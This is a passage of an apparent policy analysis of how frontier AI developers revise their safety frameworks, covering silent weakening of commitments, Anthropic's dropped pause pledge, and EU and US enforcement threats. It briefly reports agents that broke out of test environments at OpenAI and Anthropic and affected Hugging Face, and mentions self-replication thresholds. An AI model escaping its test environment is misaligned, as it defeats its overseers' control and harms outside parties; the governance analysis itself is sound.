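Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64 per cent, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 per cent. In one partial case, Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

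| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
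| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Long explanations were not much more informative than short ones. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, but two-thirds of the material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Developers that listed more individual changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes, although eight pairs are too few to establish this. A redline reveals more changes almost by definition. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's smaller, redlined revisions, the redline marked all five material changes, whereas a reader of the changelog and version history alone would have missed two.

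Some developers also replaced a framework file without giving it a new version number. Meta did this in 2025, leaving two different documents labelled version 1.1. The newer one no longer covered models that only matched the existing frontier.

#### Did commitments get weaker?

Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Those changes were also harder to discover, since 70 per cent of them were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

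The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Added and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the 230 that developers weakened, removed or relocated. Developers therefore rewrote their frameworks extensively in both directions, but these counts are not enough to determine whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because adding a promise to consider something does not make up for losing a promise to act.

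The difference in visibility almost disappears on the lenient reading, with 33 per cent of weakenings silent and 30 per cent of strengthenings. Developers seem to have described weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, but they were about as likely to mention them in some form. Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual promises that changed under each theme, but this does not explain why the gaps favour the company. The second explanation fits the pattern better: an organisation that wants to look responsible would describe what it has added more clearly than what it has loosened. Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to conceal anything.

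The study's main limitation is that language models did much of the coding and all of the checks on it. They were Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, although neither of Anthropic's traced revisions does especially well in the results. The author settled disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently. When two further models coded a sample, their agreement with the study on whether a change was announced fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

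When the author re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, so the lenient figure is much less reliable. Both rates are lower when sections of a framework are counted instead of single commitments, at 49 per cent (strict) and 20 per cent (lenient). There is no comparable study of another industry to show whether these rates are unusual.

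When a developer weakens a rule without announcing the change, other developers cannot learn from it and reviewers cannot challenge it. This is true even if staff had excellent evidence that the rule was useless and were right to weaken it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels of increasing strictness. It committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever the company could build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for them.

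In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests of its models from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. Anthropic tried a rule, noticed a problem and adjusted the rule, which makes this one of the better candidates for policy learning. However, the changelog gives no examples of tests that suffered under the old schedule, and testing less often is also cheaper.

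Anthropic gave less evidence for another change in that version. It had treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to require stricter safeguards, but it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to further study and faster preparation. In the changelog, Anthropic says it now believes that such abilities, at the level first considered, would not require the stricter safeguards, but it cites no result that prompted the change.

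In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model already on sale. This may well be correct, but Anthropic first applied the standard that same month, so a wish to comply on time would explain the change equally well.

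#### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The commitment to pause weakened in stages. Zhu found that the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to use interim measures when it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, and that the company's explanation did not mention this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that unconditional promise in February 2026.

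Anthropic (2026) published an unusually frank assessment with the new version. As the company had hoped, the policy had led staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had soon adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

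Another reason was that governments had acted slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. There was also a technical reason, which was that the highest level of protection against theft might be beyond any single company. In a report, the research organisation RAND considered it "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies.

The text of the policy adds an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

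- If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, though not necessarily delay.

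The last promise commits Anthropic to the kind of copying that experimentalists hope for. Keeping it depends on Anthropic knowing what its competitors do, and the policy acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, so a promise that lapses in that situation gives little protection. If several developers adopt such clauses, they may also lower their standards together. Some safety advocates think the years spent on conditional commitments would have been better spent persuading legislators to regulate AI development directly. Defenders of these commitments reply that political support for slowing AI down outright was even weaker, and that testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards has at least influenced how companies behave and what some laws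 require.

#### Learning or competition?

The February 2026 change has a mixed result on the test set out earlier. Anthropic reported real experience, including ambiguous tests and an inconclusive trial, and stated what it used to believe and what it believes now. It also changed the rule, but only partly in the direction this experience supports. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that is a reason to improve the tests or to be cautious, as Anthropic says it had been in such cases, but a weak reason to give up a pause.

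The argument about competition explains more of the change. It is a forecast, since Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Usually an investigator has to infer that competition influenced a revision, but here the company gives it as its reason. A company can learn about competitors and governments, and Anthropic may have judged them correctly. But it learned that keeping its old promise could put it at too great a competitive disadvantage, not that the promise was unnecessary for safety.

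Anthropic's process for such decisions also limits how far outsiders can test them. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. No other developer or public authority has to review the reasons first.

#### The versions since February 2026

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Two of these revisions changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that gains from AI would then only be making up for losses elsewhere, so there would be no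 strong reason to expect acceleration. In the changelog, Anthropic attributes the revision to issues that came up in discussion. The revision also rules out one way of reaching a threshold that would bring expensive obligations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. This is useful because readers can consider the new rules alongside evidence about the models they apply to. In November, METR concluded that July's models might already have crossed the threshold. By 19 November, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If METR's findings prompted this, it would be a case of outside review leading a developer to act, though under an existing rule.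 The timing alone cannot establish that, because Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was accusing it of racing towards AI that can improve itself.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic had said beforehand how it would judge success, which makes the result more credible, but it also chose the goal,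 ran the comparison and graded the result. A reviewer from another company might have asked whether beating that year's bounty participants was still a demanding standard.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework as a "Beta" in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version's changelog had twelve items for 42 material changes, 30 of which Zhu classified as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. OpenAI did announce one of the most important changes, a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Because the clause depends on what competitors do, competition clearly helps explain it, whatever else OpenAI had learned by then.

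The changelog did not mention some other changes. The Beta had promised that OpenAI would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The new version replaced this promise with a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. It also included a footnote saying that smaller or modified copies of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. There may be good technical reasons for the footnote, since a copy of a harmless model will often be harmless too, but without an explanation other developers cannot judge whether those reasons apply to their own models.

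The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. Three months later, the EU's Code named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. A company with extensive experience of its own models and the experts drafting a shared goal had reached different conclusions about the same danger. In an experimentalist regime, someone would have asked both to explain the difference.

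The changes since July 2026 have a better-documented starting point, because a result was observed and independently described before the rules changed. OpenAI changed some of its rules after the Hugging Face breach, and in September it published new ones for reporting misalignment. But public pressure began at almost the same time as the evidence appeared, as it usually does after an accident, so it is impossible to tell from the order of events which of them led to the changes.

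OpenAI's steps beyond the minimum are more informative. A company that only wanted to placate its critics would have had little reason to search for breaches nobody knew about, and OpenAI's review of past activity uncovered the one at Medicare. The continuing search also takes resources, which makes it more than a gesture. But OpenAI may have feared the legal consequences of finding such breaches late. The new reporting rules are also separate from the Preparedness Framework, so they can make failures more visible without changing which capabilities require stronger safeguards. To show that the breach had changed its view of the danger, OpenAI would have to connect a change in those thresholds or safeguards to what the investigators found.

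### Reviewing the shared goals

European and Californian rules give much more detail on how developers should revise their frameworks than on how anyone should revise the goals. According to Zhu, signatories to the Code must assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and must reach the AI Office within five business days. SB 53 also requires an annual review, and a large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

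A developer could comply with either rule without making clear what it had changed. For instance, it could write that it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive" without listing the promises it had dropped. The strict silent revision rate was 60 per cent for the three explained revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after it. These figures show no sign of improvement, but there are too few revisions to judge the law. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and its direction. This would take little work, since the people who edit a framework know what they have edited. The AI Office could check the lists because it receives the successive versions.

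Legal duties may make a framework's history harder to follow. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements. The compliance framework's changelog lists four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three by the time Zhu collected the documents, so outsiders could not compare the versions. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026. Keeping two documents is reasonable if a company wants to promise more than the law requires, but a commitment can disappear from one and reappear in weaker form in the other, as Anthropic's plans for security audits did.

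California has the more definite timetable for revising the shared goals. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. Only the legislature can change them. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which comes closest to stating the goal. If incidents showed that manipulation or attacks directed by humans were more dangerous than legislators had assumed, the review would not be an obvious place to report it.

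From 2027, SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Legislators could learn from developers' experience that a certain kind of failure was becoming common, but not which developers had avoided it. The report would therefore be more useful for identifying goals that need attention than for finding remedies.

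Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge. The Act does not require the Office to present developers' results to a meeting that can amend the Code. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had such a meeting every four years, but the AI Office would have to organise a comparison of developers' results on its own initiative.

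Developers' experience influenced the shared texts when officials first wrote them. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, contributed principles that helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code. The claim is self-interested but plausible, since all three require developers to write much the same kind of document. Nobody has yet shown that a shared goal changed because developers tried different ways of meeting it and somebody compared the results, which is unsurprising because the texts are still new. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed principles for further AI legislation, which is consistent with his company's view that some precautions have to apply to everyone. One chief executive's proposal contributes to that discussion, but it cannot replace a comparison of several companies' results.

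Influence in the other direction, from regulation to company frameworks, is easier to find, but it has not always improved them. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog only that it was aligning the timetable with regulatory obligations. The European and Californian rules were presumably meant as a minimum, but Microsoft seems to have used them as a reason to review its framework half as often.

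### Keeping pace with the models

An annual review would be frequent in most fields of policy. Whether it is frequent enough for frontier AI depends on how much models can change in a year. One common measure is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, after m months it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>m/d</sup>. The table gives this factor for doubling every four months and, for comparison, every eight.

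| Time between reviews | Growth if the length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 8 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | 64 times |

At the faster rate, a rule written for models that can do one-hour tasks would apply a year later to models that can do a full day's work. If officials reopened the rule only every two years, it would apply to models that can do more than a week and a half's work. The Montreal Protocol's four-year interval suited refrigerants, which changed far more slowly, but it would be too long for models because the tasks they can do would become thousands of times longer between reviews.

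Task length does not measure danger, so an eightfold increase does not mean that the risk has grown eightfold or that every rule is out of date. A duty to report incidents within two days works as well for a strong model as for a weak one. Rules that describe particular abilities, tests or safeguards are the most likely to fail. For example, filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison may do little to restrain an agent that can order the ingredients.

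More frequent reviews are an obvious answer, but they have drawbacks. In the 2024 case, Anthropic found that testing every three months made it harder to test well. Evidence also takes time to collect. If the reach of models doubles every four months, the results of a six-month laboratory trial will describe models with about a third of the reach of the newest ones. Reviewers who always wait for complete evidence will therefore always be making decisions about older models. Very frequent revisions are also harder for outsiders to follow, especially when developers do not list what they have changed.

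It would help if events as well as dates could trigger a review. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms) or after six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. The shared texts could use similar triggers. A serious incident at one company, or a test in which several models passed a threshold at once, could oblige the AI Office to reconsider its guidance without reopening the whole Code. The goal could then stay fairly stable while the measures changed more often, as happened under the Montreal Protocol.

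Whoever sets a threshold can also allow for the growth in capabilities they expect before the next review. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models can carry out a 40-hour cyberattack autonomously. If the length of tasks its models can complete doubles every four months and it reviews the threshold once a year, it would have to require the safeguards once models can manage five-hour attacks. With a review every six months, the threshold could be about 14 hours. Less frequent reviews therefore require stricter thresholds, so a developer that finds those too burdensome has a reason of its own to review them more often.

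## What makes reluctant developers take part

Most arrangements for comparing AI developers depend on the developers' goodwill, and even a developer that values shared learning may leave the work to its rivals. Experimentalists rely on the penalty default to give such developers a reason to contribute.

### From contract law to regulation

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in a 1989 article on incomplete contracts. When a contract does not cover something, a court fills the gap with a default rule. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a rule that one or both parties dislike, because the parties will then reveal information in order to replace it. The usual view had been that courts should choose the rule most parties would have agreed on.

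An English case of 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*, shows how this works. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late to the engineers who were to copy it, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller who wants to be covered for such losses has to tell the carrier that a delivery is urgent, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss, millers could keep quiet, and carriers would not know which deliveries were urgent.

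The default can even be a rule that nobody would choose. In American sales law, a court will usually supply a reasonable price if the parties forgot to agree on one, but it will not enforce a contract that fails to state a quantity. In effect the default quantity is zero. This gets people to write down the quantity they want, which is much easier for them than guessing it would be for a court.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea from single contracts to regimes that must keep writing new rules. In the miller's case, one party had the relevant information. Under strategic uncertainty, even the best-informed party's knowledge is incomplete and soon out of date, so a single disclosure is not enough. The authorities instead threaten to impose an outcome that everyone fears unless the parties set up a system to vouch for the information they share and act on it.

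*Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor, 2016) describes the penalty default as a draconian sanction, such as exclusion from a valuable market. It typically follows a persistent failure to supply information that others need, or to use such information in good faith. The sanction may come from national law, from powerful states (as with the threats of trade sanctions under the Montreal Protocol), or from companies' fear of damage to their brands. Refusal to cooperate triggers the sanction, so a developer that took part honestly and still had an accident would not face it.

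### Does the threat come from the state after all?

Experimentalism may be less new than its proponents claim if governments have to threaten people into cooperating. A rival account holds that negotiated rule-making works because it takes place in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that public authorities can decide for themselves if the negotiators fail.

Börzel applied this account to the EU in *European Governance* (2007). Member states mostly negotiate agreements, but the European Commission can take a government to court for breaking European law, and national courts must carry out the European court's rulings. Börzel also found that business and civil society seldom had a real say at the European level. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* (2012), she asked whether Sabel and Zeitlin's concept was distinct from earlier ones.

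Some evidence suggests that reluctant parties take part when government might otherwise act. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* summarises a study of the European paper and PVC industries, which were willing to regulate themselves because they feared legislation. They also needed at least a weak threat from government to carry out their promises, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough. Similarly, an EU procedure lets employers and unions negotiate agreements that then become law. Sabel and Zeitlin count only six such agreements between 1992 and about 2007, and they accept that the procedure works only when legislators are ready to act and both sides expect a better deal from each other than from legislation.

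Sabel and Zeitlin argue that reluctant parties' reasons for taking part depend on what the authorities could achieve alone. In the shadow of hierarchy, officials have an almost acceptable solution of their own, and the negotiators can calculate how much they would gain by improving on it. Under a penalty default, the official solution is so unworkable that the parties see it as a disaster, which makes the threat of imposing it effective.

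Both sides cite the Florence Electricity Forum, where regulators, governments and companies worked out rules for Europe's electricity market. When talks stalled, for example over charges for sending power across borders, the Commission threatened to use competition law, which could make refusal painful. Burkard Eberlein, who studied the forum, was attracted to the hierarchy account, but he found that competition law could not have produced the forum's detailed rules because it deals with cases one at a time and after the event.

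This is a good answer to the charge that experimentalism is only hierarchy under another name. It does not show that experimentalism can do without state authority, and Sabel and Zeitlin do not claim that it can. In their 2012 reply to critics, they admitted that their theory had neglected the question of when penalty defaults are available. This gap is serious because a government that imposes an unworkable solution will suffer too, so the parties may doubt that it will go ahead.

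Both kinds of threat exist in frontier AI. A government can use plain hierarchy to order a developer to hand over its test results. But if nobody knows which safeguards will work against the next generation of models, the government cannot order the developer to use them, and its strongest threats for that purpose are blunt ones, such as keeping a model off the market.

### How large the threat has to be

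Suppose that a developer loses 10 by taking part in peer review, in staff time and secrecy, and gains 4 from what it learns from the others. Joining leaves it 6 worse off, so it will join only if it expects to lose more than 6 by refusing. The expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. A penalty of 100 is enough if the developer thinks it more than 6 per cent likely, and a penalty of 10 is enough only if the developer thinks it more than 60 per cent likely. A penalty of 5 is too small even if it is certain. Héritier and Lehmkuhl likewise stress that companies' response to a threatened law depends on how likely they think legislators are to pass it.

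A developer's decision can also depend on whether joining removes the threat and on who receives the lessons. If a penalty of 100 is 10 per cent likely for a developer that refuses and still 5 per cent likely for one that joins, joining reduces the expected penalty by only 5, and the developer stays out. If a developer that refuses can read the results anyway, the lessons, worth 4, are no longer a reason to join, and the threat has to exceed 10. A regime can therefore rely on weaker threats if it protects members who report honestly and keeps some of the most useful findings for members.

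### The threats developers face now

Treating the measures below as penalty defaults for a system of peer review is an interpretation, and legislators and officials have not described them that way. The table covers the same four questions for each measure, and its likelihood entries are rough judgements.

| Source of the threat | Size | Likelihood | Who can invoke it | Does cooperation avoid it? |
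|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restrictions on selling the model | Questions already sent; a fine or restriction much less likely | European Commission | Mostly, if cooperation means complying and answering the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Uncertain, since vague promises are hard to break | State attorney general | Yes, if the developer reports and keeps to its own framework |
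| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations | Untested | State attorney general | Yes, in the same sense |
| Illinois's audit law | Depends on what follows a bad audit | High for an audit, lower for any penalty | The state, drawing on the audit | Partly; an honest audit can still go badly |
| Liability | Potentially enormous after a disaster | Low until someone suffers harm and can prove the cause | Injured people and companies | No, though it may help to show that the developer took care |
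| Buyers and public opinion | From trivial to the loss of major customers | High after a scandal, otherwise low | Anyone with a choice of supplier, or an audience | Unreliably, since candour can itself cause the scandal |

#### The European Commission

The Commission can make the largest legal threat. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

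The AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient. These powers resemble the miller's case in one respect, because they leave companies worse off if they stay silent.

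The Office's handling of the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of how likely it is to go further. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. The objection is that the Act covers models on the market, and these were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has decided this yet, so a company could reasonably discount the threat.

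On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She still described formal investigations as a possible next step. Three months after receiving its powers, the Commission was using them to find out what had happened, which is a sensible way to start but does little to make refusing to cooperate riskier.

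Politics may also make a large fine less likely. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered harmful to American technology companies. And if the Commission took a popular model off the market, it would hurt European businesses that depended on that model.

The AI Act once contained something very close to a penalty default in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense. If the Code of Practice was not ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies that wanted influence over the details therefore had a reason to help draft the Code. However, this threat applied to drafting the Code, and it lost most of its force when the Commission approved the text.

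Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way, and the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. These rules give developers a modest incentive to sign but almost none to learn from each other, because a developer could answer all the Commission's questions and avoid a fine without telling its rivals anything.

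#### The American states

The state fines are tiny by comparison. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in less than half an hour. Even California's smallest covered developers, with revenue just above $500 million, would lose only 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue for a single violation. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity and perhaps expose internal documents. But the fine alone would not lead a developer to change a major model's release date.

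Audits are more promising because they produce information even when no penalty follows. But Illinois's audits would have the same weakness as embedded evaluators if each auditor knew one company well and could not compare it with others.

#### Courts, customers and campaigners

Liability can be far larger than any of these fines. A developer whose model helped cause a disaster could owe more than the company was worth, but it could not pay the excess, so the excess would not deter it further. Claimants also have to show that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal, a user and several pieces of software all played a part.

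Liability may also discourage the sharing that experimentalists want, since an admission can become evidence in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, partly reverses this incentive. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Like the rule about the forgotten quantity, this presumption is useful even when it is wrong, because it gives companies a reason to produce the evidence. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

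Buyers can act much sooner. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy from any developer that stayed out of an industry review, without having to prove that the developer's models were dangerous. Large customers would have more influence if they all asked for the same thing. But if they judged developers only by the number of incidents they admitted, developers would have a reason not to report them. Campaigners can draw attention to a developer's refusal to take part, but experience in the paper and PVC industries suggests that their scrutiny will not keep companies to their promises without some threat from government.

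### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies are to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

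In the worked example, refusing carries no legal penalty. A company that embarrassed the president might still lose government contracts or favourable treatment, which for some companies could matter more than a fine from California. But this threat depends on the president's mood. A developer cannot tell in advance what would trigger it or whether honest participation would protect it, so it may learn to stay on good terms with the White House rather than report failures. The accord's advantage is that rival companies make the same promises.

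The accord could also weaken the other threats if Washington treated it as a reason to override state law. Federal politicians have already tried to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the constitution.

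Companies often complain that they would face fifty different sets of rules. To an experimentalist, this patchwork could serve as a penalty default, regardless of the size of the fines, because no developer wants conflicting requirements and nobody would design them on purpose. Congress could offer to override some state requirements for developers that took part in a federal system of reporting and peer review, while other developers remained fully subject to state law. Developers would then have a reason to join and to stay in.

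If Congress overrode the state laws unconditionally, it would give up this threat and get nothing in return. Companies would save the cost of complying with several laws, but their incentive to cooperate would have to come from Europe, the courts or their customers. The case for national rules is respectable, since a state may regulate badly and its mistakes affect developers everywhere. But that is an argument for replacing the state laws, and the accord is too weak to replace them.

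### Binding one developer or all of them

Developers often argue that a company bound by strict rules will lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Virkkunen also warns, in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, that competitive pressure could lead companies to release products they have not tested enough.

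The argument that safety rules put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals is much stronger against pausing alone than against taking part in peer review, although companies sometimes use it against both. A company that delays a model for six months while its rivals carry on may lose customers for good. Answering a common questionnaire about incidents takes some staff time and may be embarrassing, but it will rarely decide who wins the market.

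Even so, a developer's willingness to take part will depend on what it expects the others to do. In the earlier example, if a developer that joins alone learns nothing and loses a further 5 in business to its rivals, joining alone costs 15, while joining with the others still costs 6. A developer that expects to lose 8 by refusing will then join if it believes the others will, and stay out if it believes they won't. The same threat can therefore produce full participation or none. A government could raise the expected loss from refusing above 15, but it would be easier to convince every developer that its rivals will join.

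For that, the threat has to reach all of them. The EU's rules come closest because they apply to anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies, and that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so rivals may face different duties for now.

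A developer could escape a threat to its market access by keeping its best model out of Europe. It would lose European revenue, but it could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for its own research. According to the Commission official, the Act would apply to a model in testing only if it got out and affected the European market. The threat is therefore weakest against a company that gains most from using its models internally. Such use may become more valuable as AI does more AI research. To close this gap, the countries where developers train their models, above all the United States and China, would have to make similar threats.

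A penalty that falls on the whole industry can let individual developers leave it to others to take part. Suppose legislators promise to impose a harsh licensing law unless at least ten of twelve developers join a review. Until ten have joined, each developer may hope that others will make up the number. After that, the remaining two can stay out without triggering the law. Penalizing each developer that refuses avoids this problem. The penalty can also be smaller, and governments are more likely to carry out a small threat than a severe one.

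The AI Office could begin without a new law. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and which models were involved. Virkkunen told ECO that other companies have had incidents too. If the Office asked every provider of a model with systemic risk the same questions, all would answer under the same threat of a fine, and no company would be alone in admitting its failures. The Office may ask only for what it needs to check compliance, and its duty of confidentiality limits what it can pass on, but it could still publish combined findings and use them in its guidance. Getting one developer to act on another's failure would remain harder, because companies can currently be fined for breaking rules and withholding information, but not for failing to do so.

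## Whether frontier AI meets the theory's conditions

A strong enough threat can bring a reluctant developer into a peer review, but experimentalism may still be the wrong method for the problem. Experimentalists expect it to work only under certain conditions. De Burca and colleagues doubt that it will thrive where mistakes could be very harmful and irreversible, and many people fear that frontier AI could lead to such mistakes.

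### When experimentalism should work

Strategic uncertainty is a condition because people who think they already know the answer have little reason to explore. Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing*, describe a poverty programme that the international financial institutions set up with all the formal parts of the experimentalist cycle, even though their officials were convinced they knew the remedy. The officials took little interest in what individual countries had found, and the countries, knowing this, took part only as a formality.

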